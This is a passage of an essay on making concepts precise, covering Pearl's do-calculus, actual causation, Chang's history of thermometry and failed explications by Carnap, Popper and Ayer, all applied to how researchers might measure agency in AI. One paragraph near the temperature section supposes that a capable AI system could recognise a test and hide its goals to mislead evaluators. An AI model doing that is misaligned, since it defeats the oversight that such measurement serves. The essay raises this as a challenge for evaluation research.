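3. The whole effect passes through tar, so P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′).

Nothing on the right-hand side requires an experiment or a test for the gene, but the assumptions are strong. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), Guido Imbens, an economist who has worked with Rubin, reports two objections from the statistician David Freedman. The gene might affect tar deposits, and smoking might cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer.

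In 1995 Pearl published three general rules for such derivations, called the *do-calculus*. The conditions for using them concern which variables are separated in the graph, meaning that every path between them is blocked, after one has deleted certain arrows. Put roughly, the rules allow a person to

- add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome;
- exchange "we set Z to z" for "we saw that Z was z" when no open back-door path connects Z with the outcome;
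- add or drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

Pearl proved that the rules never lead to a wrong result and conjectured that they were sufficient. In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved the conjecture, and Huang and Valtorta proved it independently in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. An effect is *identifiable* if any two models that have the same graph and give the same positive probabilities to the observed variables also give the same effect. The proofs show that the three rules and ordinary probability theory are enough to derive a formula for every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta also showed that the rule about irrelevant observations follows from the other two.

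The proofs come with an algorithm that either finds a formula or reports failure. If it fails, two models fit the graph and all possible observations but give different values for the effect, so no analysis of the same information could succeed. Like Turing's result about the decision problem, this ends the search for a method. But the theorem assumes that the graph is correct and that the probabilities are known exactly, so it does not help anyone who has doubts about the graph or only a small sample.

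Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to effects within a subgroup in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*. Kivva and colleagues point out that nobody had formally defined completeness for identification problems in general. They supplied a definition and confirmed the earlier results, but found a limit to the rules when researchers have several partial sets of data. In their example, one set covers X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. These determine the joint distribution of W and T, but no sequence of the rules can derive it. They compare this with equations of the fifth degree, whose solutions cannot in general be written with roots and ordinary arithmetic.

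### How far scientists use the method

Health researchers use causal graphs to decide which variables to adjust for. In *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) found 234 original articles published between 1999 and 2017 that reported using them, 172 of them since the start of 2015, but still considered the graphs relatively rare in the field. Of the 144 articles that made a graph available, only eight cited evidence for any of its arrows. No article reported testing its graph against its data, although most graphs imply independences that researchers can check.

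Leading medical journals do not do much better. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 70 per cent of the graphs, the study's researchers did not say what evidence supported the arrows. For 54 per cent, the adjustments in the analysis did not match those the graph implied. Both reviews looked only at articles that use graphs, so they are better evidence of how well researchers use graphs than of how often.

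Imbens reports that graphs have become popular in computer science but have had little effect on economics. A popular textbook on causal methods, *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, contains none. He contrasts this with the regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Economists ignored it for decades but adopted it quickly in the 2000s, after several persuasive studies. He complains that the literature on graphs offers mostly "toy" models and can look like "a set of solutions in search of problems".

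### What the researcher must supply

The do-operator does not reduce causation to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as an "appropriately exogenous causal process". An intervention on a drug's dose must change the dose without affecting recovery except through the dose, and must not be correlated with other causes of recovery. Since this description is itself causal, defining causation in terms of interventions seems circular.

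James Woodward, who has done most to develop this account, replies that the circle is harmless. To find out whether a coin toss is a suitable intervention on the dose, a doctor needs to know some causal facts about the coin but not whether the drug works, so she can use some causal knowledge to gain more. The reply succeeds for anyone who wants to test causal claims, but not for someone who, like Hume, wants to know what causation is in terms that don't already include it. David Lewis had hoped for such an account, based on what would have happened if a small miracle had prevented the cause. In his *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* (2023), Woodward doubts that one can say where to insert the miracle without causal information.

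The researcher must also supply the variables and the graph. Cartwright summed this up in 1989 as "no causes in, no causes out". She also questions whether one can always replace a single equation without changing the others. In a carburettor, the shape of one chamber influences several processes at once, so changing the shape changes them all. Defenders reply that the equations then do not represent separate mechanisms and should be rewritten. That may be true, but nobody can then find the right equations from the data alone.

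Imbens illustrates the point with an example from Pearl's 1995 paper, about whether fumigating soil increases crop yields by killing eelworms. Pearl's graph includes the birds that eat the worms. Imbens adds an arrow from birds to crops, since birds also eat seeds, and one from fumigation to birds, since it may affect their food. He argues that anyone can think of reasons to add an arrow, but it is difficult to convince an audience that an arrow is absent, and the calculation depends on which arrows are absent.

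He also thinks that graphs leave out assumptions that economists need. Suppose that a lottery makes some men 15 percentage points more likely to serve in the army, and that these men later earn $300 a year less on average. Hidden causes may affect both service and earnings, so a graph of the case does not identify the average effect of service. But if the lottery affects earnings only through service, and never keeps out a man who would otherwise have served, then service cost the men whom the lottery brought into the army an average of $2,000 a year ($300/0.15). The second assumption is easy to state with potential outcomes but has no natural place in a graph.

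Pearl thinks "no mortal" can judge the usual potential-outcome assumptions in problems with dozens of variables. Imbens concedes that few economists could, but says they rarely face such problems because they look for situations simple enough to analyse in a few well-understood ways. Both seem right about their own cases. Both sides agree about what an effect is and disagree mainly about how best to state the assumptions behind an estimate.

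### What caused this event?

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about *actual causation*, which a structural model does not settle without a further definition. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. This test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same harm. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she had not thrown.

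Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that applies the but-for test under altered circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw. They restricted which alterations count, so that Billy's throw does not also become a cause. But Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead. If B had shot and C had not, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded B's gun. The 2001 definition therefore counts A's loading as a cause of death, although B never fired the gun.

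In 2005 Halpern and Pearl also required that the effect still occur when one makes only some of the alterations. If C does not shoot and B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading is no longer a cause. More counterexamples followed. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) acknowledged a "serious defect" in the Halpern-Pearl definition and repaired it by adding information about what is normal. In 2015 Halpern changed the definition again, so that one may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. In the bottle example, one holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, which then breaks only if Suzy throws.

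Halpern's 2015 definition has its own problem case, from Rosenberg and Glymour, which *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses after proposing a rival definition. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and any one of the shots would have been enough to kill the victim. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have shot, so he is a cause. If any other member had held back, the victim would still have died, even with the other facts held fixed. The definition therefore counts the leader as the only cause of the death, though every member shot the victim.

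Halpern admitted in 2015 that he knew of no convincing argument that any such definition is the right one, and hoped only to show that his was useful. Researchers still propose new definitions, some outside structural models. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), for example, uses a logic of actions. The dispute matters for agency because saying that a system did something *because* it had a certain goal is a claim about what caused a particular action.

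### Carnap's criteria again

Pearl's concept is very exact. Given a model, one can calculate the effect of any intervention, and the completeness theorem specifies which effects one can learn without intervening. The concept is also simple, since an intervention replaces one equation, although the graphs in the health studies that Tennant and colleagues reviewed typically had about 12 variables and 29 arrows.

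The do-operator only partly meets Carnap's similarity criterion. It agrees with ordinary judgement about barometers and kidney stones, where probability alone does not. It also captures what people mean when they ask what would happen if they did something, but not what they mean when they ask who or what was responsible for a death.

The concept has been very fruitful in theorems and moderately so in practice. It gives researchers a principled reason to adjust for one variable and not another, which the older statistical language lacked. But evidence that graphs have led to better answers about medicine or the economy is more limited than one might expect from the mathematics, and the reviews of published graphs found that many researchers do not defend their arrows.

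Some researchers now define agents using structural causal models, and such a definition can be no more certain than the graph it relies on. To detect a goal in a trained machine, a researcher would first have to find the right variables and arrows inside it, a task Pearl left to subject-matter experts.

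## Temperature: measuring a quantity before defining it

Turing, Shannon and Kolmogorov each made a concept precise by stating a definition or axioms. With temperature, precise measurement came first. By the 1840s physicists could measure it to a fraction of a degree, but every definition they had depended on the behaviour of a particular substance, such as mercury, or on a theory of heat that they later gave up. Neither Soares nor Wentworth lists temperature, but it may be the most useful precedent for researchers who want to measure agency and cannot yet define it.

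Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructs this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of its tables and quotations.

### The circle

Suppose someone wants to know whether a mercury thermometer is accurate. She cannot observe temperature directly, so she infers it from the height of the mercury, using a law that connects the two. She could find this law by recording the height of the mercury at many known temperatures, but to know those temperatures she already needs an accurate thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic (law-based) measurement.

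The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Makers marked the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance between the marks evenly. Here are the readings of three such thermometers in the same surroundings.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
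| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If mercury expands evenly with temperature, then water does not, and if water does, then mercury does not. The table is consistent with either.

### Thermoscopes and fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. Around 1600 they began to use thermoscopes, tubes in which a fluid rises and falls, with no numerical scale. A thermoscope can show that one thing is warmer than another, but not by how much. People had reason to trust it because it mostly agreed with touch, and they then trusted it over touch when the two disagreed. For example, if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermoscope gives a single reading. Under Chang's *principle of respect*, a new standard should agree sufficiently with the old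 one but need not agree everywhere.

A numerical scale also needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included the greatest summer heat, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person can bear to hold a hand in. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman kept his own standards. A thermoscope is enough to rule out bad candidates, since one can check whether its fluid returns to the same mark each time.

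Boiling water was a troublesome fixed point for thermometers because its temperature varied. In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc reported that water grew more than a degree hotter between its first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air made water bubble before it truly boiled, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), the airless water reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.000 °C in a metal one.

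Henry Cavendish recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam from boiling water, which worked better than dipping it in the water. In 1842 François Marcet found that when water boiled at over 105 °C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam without dust can cool below its usual condensation point without condensing. The steam point had seemed fixed because air on Earth is nearly always dusty and nobody had filtered it, so thermometer makers had relied on it for a century without knowing why it worked.

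### Regnault's test

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture's temperature should be halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer in the mixture read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

De Luc's test assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature. John Dalton denied this in 1808, based on a theory that heat was a material substance called caloric. Other believers in caloric thought De Luc's figures were wrong in the opposite direction. People could not use the test to choose between thermometers until they agreed about heat.

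In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that required almost no theory. He reasoned that a type of thermometer could give true temperatures only if all thermometers of that type agreed with one another, a property he called *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. Mercury in one kind of crystal and mercury in ordinary glass both agreed with an air thermometer at 100 °C, but when the air thermometer read 350 °C, the crystal one read 360.5 °C and the ordinary glass one read 354 °C. Air thermometers passed when Regnault filled two of them with air at different pressures, 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point, and found that their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C.

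Regnault used mercury thermometers inside this apparatus to correct for the air in its narrow connecting tubes. Chang defends this because there was little air in the tubes, and because Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

The test assumes that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify. It may also fail to settle which thermometer is correct, because two types could each pass and still disagree, or every type could fail. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 °C, which showed that gases do not all behave alike. He had good grounds for rejecting mercury at high temperatures, but not for claiming that air thermometers measured true temperature.

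### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. He based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives up the rest to a cold body. Carnot had proved in 1824 that the efficiency of a reversible engine depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on the fluid that drives it.

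In 1848 Thomson defined a degree so that one unit of heat descending by one degree always produces the same amount of work. On this scale 200 °C on the air thermometer became about 180. By 1854 he had accepted that engines convert heat into work instead of merely letting it descend, and he replaced the definition with

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

where Q₁ is the heat that a reversible engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives up at T₂. Suppose that such an engine runs between boiling water and melting ice. For every 373 units of heat it takes in, it gives up 273 and turns 100 into work. The two temperatures are therefore in the ratio 373 to 273, and if there are to be 100 degrees between them, they must be 373 and 273.

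Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson still had to connect the definition to instruments. He argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would indicate absolute temperature exactly. To find out how far real gases depart from the ideal, he and James Joule forced them through a narrow opening and measured the change in temperature, which would be zero for an ideal gas. They calculated that an air thermometer was off by at most about 0.04 degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water, and was 0.41 degrees too low at 300 °C. *T Falls Apart* (2023) reports later measurements in which a constant-volume air thermometer was off by only 0.628 degrees at 1000 °C.

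Joule and Thomson took their readings with ordinary thermometers, so the correction relied on the instruments it was meant to correct. The physicist Hugh Callendar and the chemist Henri Le Chatelier showed how to deal with this. A real gas obeys

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is its pressure, v its volume, R a constant and φ a small correction that depends on T. To find T one needs φ, and to find φ one needs T. Callendar and Le Chatelier first put the air thermometer's reading in place of T, calculated φ, used it to correct the thermometer, and repeated the process. At the freezing point and normal pressure φ is about 0.0012, and it varies as 1/T³. So if the first reading is 0.1 per cent too high, φ comes out 0.3 per cent too low, which puts the corrected temperature off by less than 0.0004 per cent. Chang adds that one must check for every gas that the corrections keep shrinking, and that the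 corrected thermometers agree with one another.

The definition of the kelvin adopted in November 2018 fixes the value of Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. *Local Temperatures Out of Equilibrium* (2019) notes that this definition, too, does not depend on any particular substance.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this way of making progress *epistemic iteration*. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Sometimes the process only refines the earlier standard, as when thermometers gave numbers to temperatures that thermoscopes could only rank. Sometimes it changes the earlier standard, as when people came to trust thermoscopes over touch where the two disagreed. Chang compares this to looking at his scratched glasses through those same glasses and seeing the scratches.

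Explication by definition replaces a vague concept with a rule, whereas epistemic iteration first replaces it with a procedure and may reach a rule only at the end. Carnap described a development from *warm* to *warmer* to *temperature*, but he was mainly interested in which concept to adopt at each step. Chang explains how people could improve their measurements before they had a sound concept. He thinks they could not justify every step separately and did not need to, as long as each stage improved on the last.

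The principle of respect resembles Carnap's similarity, but it requires each standard to agree only with the one before it, so after several steps the latest standard may be far from the notion that people started with. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* warns of this in research on schizophrenia, where replacing patients' reports with objective measures could lead researchers to neglect aspects of conscious experience. A measure of agency might similarly drift towards whatever is easiest to test.

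Chang also denies that the iterations approached a value that existed all along. He writes that "the 'real' values only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", meaning the connection of an abstract concept to physical procedures. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but not this conclusion. He points out that physicists obtained similar values for Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, from the jittering of suspended grains and from the charge on oil drops. These methods relied on different theories, so their agreement is evidence of something in the world that does not depend on human interests. Isaac seems right about cases where such agreement occurs, but people have to make the measurements to find out whether it will.

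### The same stages for agency

Even without a definition, almost everyone would call a person planning a journey or a dog chasing a rabbit an agent, and would deny that a rock or a puddle is one. Thermostats, bacteria and companies fall in between. Context can also mislead people, just as lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. A chess program may seem to want to win when people watch it play, but not when they read its code.

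A counterpart to the thermoscope would order the cases between clear agents and clear non-agents. One possible test is to put obstacles in a system's way and see whether it reaches the same result by another route. A ball rolling downhill stops at a fence, but a dog looks for the gate. However, a dammed river may also reach the sea by another route. Most people would not call a river an agent, so they would have to refine the test or, as with the lukewarm water, revise their judgment.

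The upper fixed point for agency need not be a perfect agent, just as boiling water is not the hottest thing there is. It could be a published program that plays a specified game and that anyone can run. The history of the steam point suggests that researchers should then vary the conditions that seem irrelevant, because the program's score might depend on them.

Regnault's test would apply to each proposed measure separately. Suppose a measure scores a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues some goal. A researcher using it must choose a set of test situations, a list of candidate goals and a way of describing the system's actions. These choices correspond to the glass in Regnault's mercury thermometers. If two researchers make different but sensible choices and get very different scores for the same system, the measure fails, even if nobody knows the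 system's true degree of agency. Researchers could run such tests now on existing measures of goal-directedness. Passing is not enough, because thermometers that are all stuck at 20 degrees also agree with one another. The measure must also score a dog as more of an agent than a rock.

A measure that passes may still fail outside the range where people have tested it. According to the NYU notes, Johann Gmelin saw his thermometer fall to −120 °F in Siberia in the 1730s and 1740s and trusted it over his senses, but the reading was wrong because the mercury had frozen. Someone who develops a measure on small programs and applies it to a far more capable system could make the same mistake.

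An absolute scale would define degrees of agency without mentioning any particular test. Thomson could do this for temperature because Carnot had proved that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient. Agency would need a comparable theorem, perhaps that any two ideal agents that are alike in some measurable respect perform equally well, whatever their goals and whatever they are made of. Someone would then have to work out how far real systems depart from the ideal, as Joule and Thomson did for gases.

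### Proposals for AI and for minds

In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite Chang's work on thermometry to argue that people who evaluate AI must refine their concepts and their instruments together. They propose comparing pre-release tests with what happens in use. For example, if users often misunderstand code that a system writes, evaluators should start testing whether the code is readable as well as whether it works. They mistakenly link Kelvin's scale to quantum mechanics, but their proposal doesn't depend on this. The proposal concerns performance and safety, where what happens in use provides a second standard for judging the tests. It is less clear what the second standard would be for agency.

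*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes a recipe for such evaluations that begins with a systematic definition of a concept such as "toxicity" and then turns it into an instrument. It also cites studies in which evaluators needed several rounds to reconcile their concept with their measurements, so practice looks more like Chang's history than like the recipe. Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a formal theory of measurement but is more doubtful about the parallel with physics, because the attributes people want to measure in AI are numerous, overlap and depend on context, and the systems themselves change.

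The LessWrong post *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation* praises Chang's book for showing how a science begins. One commenter on the post expects this kind of history to become more useful as researchers learn to "measure and iterate on agency", but also expects theories of agents to be less elegant than physics and "more like biology".

Scientists who study consciousness have argued about the parallel for longer. Sceptics say nobody can calibrate a procedure for detecting consciousness, because there is no independent way to check its results. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, replies that there is nothing wrong with calibration in this field. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) defends an iterative method in which researchers repeatedly look for the best explanation of their data and use the regularities they find to detect errors in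 people's reports. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, thinks epistemic iteration faces serious challenges here because our access to consciousness is limited.

These difficulties are greater for machines. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) argues that probabilities of AI consciousness cannot be calibrated, since no AI system's status has been settled independently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a statistical model that combines 37 indicators of consciousness, and checks it on a human and a thermostat. The model gives sensible results for both, with a probability of 0.000 for the thermostat. But for a large language model, the result is 0.397 if an optimist judges which indicators are present and 0.005 if a sceptic does. Mercury and water thermometers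 similarly agreed at the two fixed points but disagreed between them.

Agency is easier to measure than consciousness in one respect, because acting for a goal should make some observable difference to what a system does. But people who agree that dogs are agents and rocks are not may still disagree about language models, the cases alignment researchers most need to settle.

### Why temperature may have been easier

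The history of thermometry is encouraging partly because thermometers turned out to measure a single quantity governed by simple laws. Bodies left in contact reach the same temperature, whatever they are made of, so almost any object can serve as a crude thermometer. Another commenter on *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation* makes this point and contrasts it with neural networks. Nobody knows of a process that gives a measuring device the same degree of agency as an agent placed next to it.

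Early thermometer makers did not know there was a single quantity either. Believers in caloric disagreed about whether temperature depended on all the heat in a body or only on the part that was free to move, and measurement improved all the same. So researchers can begin measuring agency without knowing whether it is one thing, though the attempt may end differently than it did for temperature. According to the review *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth*, Seth considers comparing consciousness to temperature but ends up comparing it to life, which biologists explained without finding a quantity that living things have more or less of. If agency is like life, several measures might each pass Regnault's test and never agree with one another. Researchers would then do better to keep several concepts for different purposes, as Carnap allowed.

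The other difference is that heat does not respond deliberately to being measured. A cold thermometer cools the water it is put into, but physicists can calculate or reduce the effect. Daniel Fahrenheit had a similar problem when he mixed fluids, because the temperature of the vessel affected the result. The remedy is to repeat the experiment, each time first bringing the vessel to the temperature just measured, until the error is small enough. This works because the vessel's effect on the result is not deliberate.

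A capable AI system might recognize a test and behave as if it had no goals of its own, or developers might train it until it scored well on the measure. Regnault's test would not expose this, because every version of a behavioural measure could give the same wrong result. Researchers could instead look for goals in the system's internal workings, but they would need to supply the variables and arrows that Pearl's method leaves to the investigator. They can use Chang's method with more confidence on bacteria, animals and small trained networks, which are unlikely to recognize a test. The resulting scale could fail for more capable systems, as Gmelin's thermometer did in Siberia when its mercury froze, and those systems might also have a reason to mislead the test.

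## Attempts that stalled, and the bias in a list of successes

Every precedent that Soares and Wentworth cite produced something that scientists or mathematicians still use. Other attempts at explication have failed. Nobody has produced a generally accepted measure of semantic information or definition of actual causation, and four better-known projects have also stalled. One is Carnap's inductive logic, for which he wrote *Logical Foundations of Probability*, the book that made explication known. The others tried to define closeness to the truth, the meaningfulness of a sentence, and knowledge. These cases matter because the argument from precedent depends on the cited successes being a fair sample of the attempts.

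### Carnap's inductive logic

Carnap wanted an explicatum for probability₁, the kind that concerns evidence. He thought its value depends only on logic and the language used to state the evidence and the hypothesis.

In an appendix to the 1950 book, Carnap proposed a function called c*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a language that has one predicate and names for four individuals. If the predicate is "black" and the individuals are ravens, each raven is black or not, so there are sixteen complete descriptions of this world. Carnap held that logic should not favour one individual over another, so he sorted the descriptions into five groups by the number of black ravens. c* gives each group a probability of 1/5 and divides it equally among its descriptions.

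| Black ravens | Descriptions in the group | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 |

At the start, the probability that the fourth raven is black is 1/2. If the first three turn out to be black, only two descriptions are still possible, one with a black fourth raven (initial probability 1/5) and one without (1/20), so the probability that the fourth is black rises to 4/5. If Carnap had given all sixteen descriptions the same probability, the two remaining ones would be equally likely, and observing some ravens would never change the probability that another is black.

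After s black ravens and no others, c* gives a probability of (s + 1)/(s + 2) that the next one is black. The probability that all the ravens in a world of N ravens are black is only (s + 1)/(N + 1). After a million black ravens in a world of a billion, this is about 0.1 per cent. In an infinite world it is zero, so no amount of evidence can make a universal law even slightly probable. Carnap proposed measuring a law's confirmation by the probability that its next instance will conform to it, which is about 0.999999 after a million black ravens. But a physicist may well think that a law has some chance of holding everywhere. From 1966 Jaakko Hintikka and others devised functions that allow this, and Maher considers the defect correctable.

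Carnap soon stopped relying on a single function. In 1952 he described an infinite family of them, which differ in a number λ that sets how slowly one learns from experience. If someone has seen s ravens, b of them black, and initially gave each raven an even chance of being black, the probability that the next one is black is

(b + λ/2)/(s + λ)

If eight of ten observed ravens are black, Carnap's formula gives a probability that the next one is black of 75 per cent when λ is 2, the value that yields c*, and 53 per cent when λ is 100. Carnap compared changing one's inductive method to replacing a saw or a car that no longer satisfies. Maher argues that 2 is the best value. Even so, the more functions Carnap accepted as adequate, the less logic alone could determine the strength of any particular piece of evidence.

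In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the dependence on language look worse. A thing is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Suppose people have examined a hundred emeralds, all before t, and all were green. Then all of them were also grue. If "green" is a basic predicate of the language, Carnap's formula with λ = 2 gives a probability of 101/102 that the next emerald is green. If "grue" is basic instead, the formula gives the same probability that the next emerald is grue, which would make it blue if nobody examines it before t.

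Carnap answered that a basic predicate must belong to one "modality", such as colour or weight, and that grue mixes colour with time. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) could say that "green" is the mixed term, because a green thing is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Carnap conceded that the notion of a modality needed further clarification. Maher thinks readers of good will can mostly tell what Carnap meant. They probably can, but then the absurd prediction is excluded by the readers' judgement rather than by the formula.

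In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved a different limit: for any confirmation function of a broad computable kind, which includes c*, there is a computable pattern that the function never comes to predict consistently, although every observation fits it. Roughly, the proof builds a sequence in which, whenever the function makes one result more probable, the other result comes next.

Carnap kept admitting more functions until his death in 1970, which moved him closer to the Bayesian view that any consistent degrees of belief are a permissible starting point. His rule that logic treats individuals alike survives in statistics as *exchangeability*, an assumption de Finetti had reached independently. Maher interprets Bayesian statisticians' probability models for particular problems as explications of inductive probability. If he is right, the project has partly succeeded, one problem at a time. Few people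 still expect logic alone to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

### Closeness to the truth

Popper held that scientists can refute theories but never establish them, and that most past theories have turned out to be false. To say that science still makes progress, he needed some false theories to be closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the solar system, which has eight planets. "There are nine planets" is false, but it seems much closer to the truth than "There are nine billion planets".

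In the early 1960s Popper defined this closeness, or *verisimilitude*, by a theory's consequences. A theory's truth content is the set of its true consequences, and its falsity content is the set of its false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A's truth content includes all of B's, B's falsity content includes all of A's, and the two theories do not have exactly the same consequences.

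Popper's definition of truthlikeness is exact and simple, and it seems to capture the ordinary idea. But in 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, under it, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives a short proof. Let A and B be false theories, and let f be a false consequence of A.

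1. Suppose that A has a true consequence a that B lacks. Then "a and f" is false and follows from A. It does not follow from B, because then a would too. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. Suppose that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. Then "if f, then g" is true, because logicians count such a sentence as true whenever its first part is false. It follows from B, because g does. It does not follow from A, because then g would too. So B also has a true consequence that A lacks.

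In either case A fails one of Popper's conditions, so A is not closer to the truth than B. The planets illustrate the second step. "There are more than a hundred planets" follows from "There are nine billion planets" but not from "There are nine planets". So the theory with nine billion planets implies "If there are nine planets, there are more than a hundred". This conditional is true because there are not nine planets, but the better theory, with nine planets, does not imply it.

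Popper wrote that he accepted the criticism "within minutes of its presentation", according to a page at the Swiss university EPFL. He was tempted to compare truth contents alone, but then adding any claim to a false theory, however silly, could improve it. "There are nine planets and all of them are made of green cheese" has every true consequence of "There are nine planets" and some more, so it would count as closer to the truth.

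Tichý suggested counting mistakes instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "It is cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, and "It is cold, dry and still" makes three. Miller objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true description is now "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". Cold, dry and still weather is also Minnesotan and Arizonan, so that theory now makes one mistake, while the cold, rainy and windy theory makes three. The ranking has reversed, though the content of both theories is the same.

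This is Goodman's difficulty again, since in both cases a formula gives sensible answers only if someone has already chosen sensible predicates. A measure of goal-directedness that counts how often a system's actions fit a goal could have the same fault if the count changes when a researcher describes the same actions differently.

Philosophers are still working on Popper's approach, on Tichý's, and on versions that count only the relevant consequences of a theory. According to PhilArchive, the current proposals partly conflict.

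### The verifiability criterion

In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, including Carnap, held that a sentence has factual meaning only if some possible observation bears on it. They wanted a criterion that would admit science and exclude metaphysics. A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) made the idea famous in English. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, recounts his attempts to state the criterion and shows how hard it is to do so.

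Ayer could not require that observations prove a sentence, because no finite number of observations proves that all men are mortal. Requiring that observations could refute it would have excluded "There is at least one red swan". He therefore proposed a weaker criterion, that a sentence is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation statement that those premises do not imply alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this counts every sentence as meaningful. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is red" together imply "This is red", which the premise does not imply alone.

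In the second edition (1946) Ayer restricted the extra premises. A sentence is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if it combines with observation statements to imply another that they do not imply alone. It is *indirectly verifiable* if it does the same with premises that are directly verifiable, true by definition, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable. Every meaningful sentence must be one or the other.

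Church's review *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949) refuted this version too. Let p, q and r be observation statements, none of which implies another, and let s be any sentence. Let T be the sentence "Either p is false and q is true, or r is true and s is false".

1. Add p to T. This rules out the first alternative, so r follows. Since r does not follow from p alone, T is directly verifiable.
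2. Add s to T. This rules out the second alternative, so q follows. If q does not follow from T alone, then s is indirectly verifiable.
3. If q does follow from T alone, it must follow from each alternative, including "r is true and s is false". Since q does not follow from r alone, the denial of s is directly verifiable.

Either s or its denial therefore counts as meaningful, even if s is "The Absolute is lazy".

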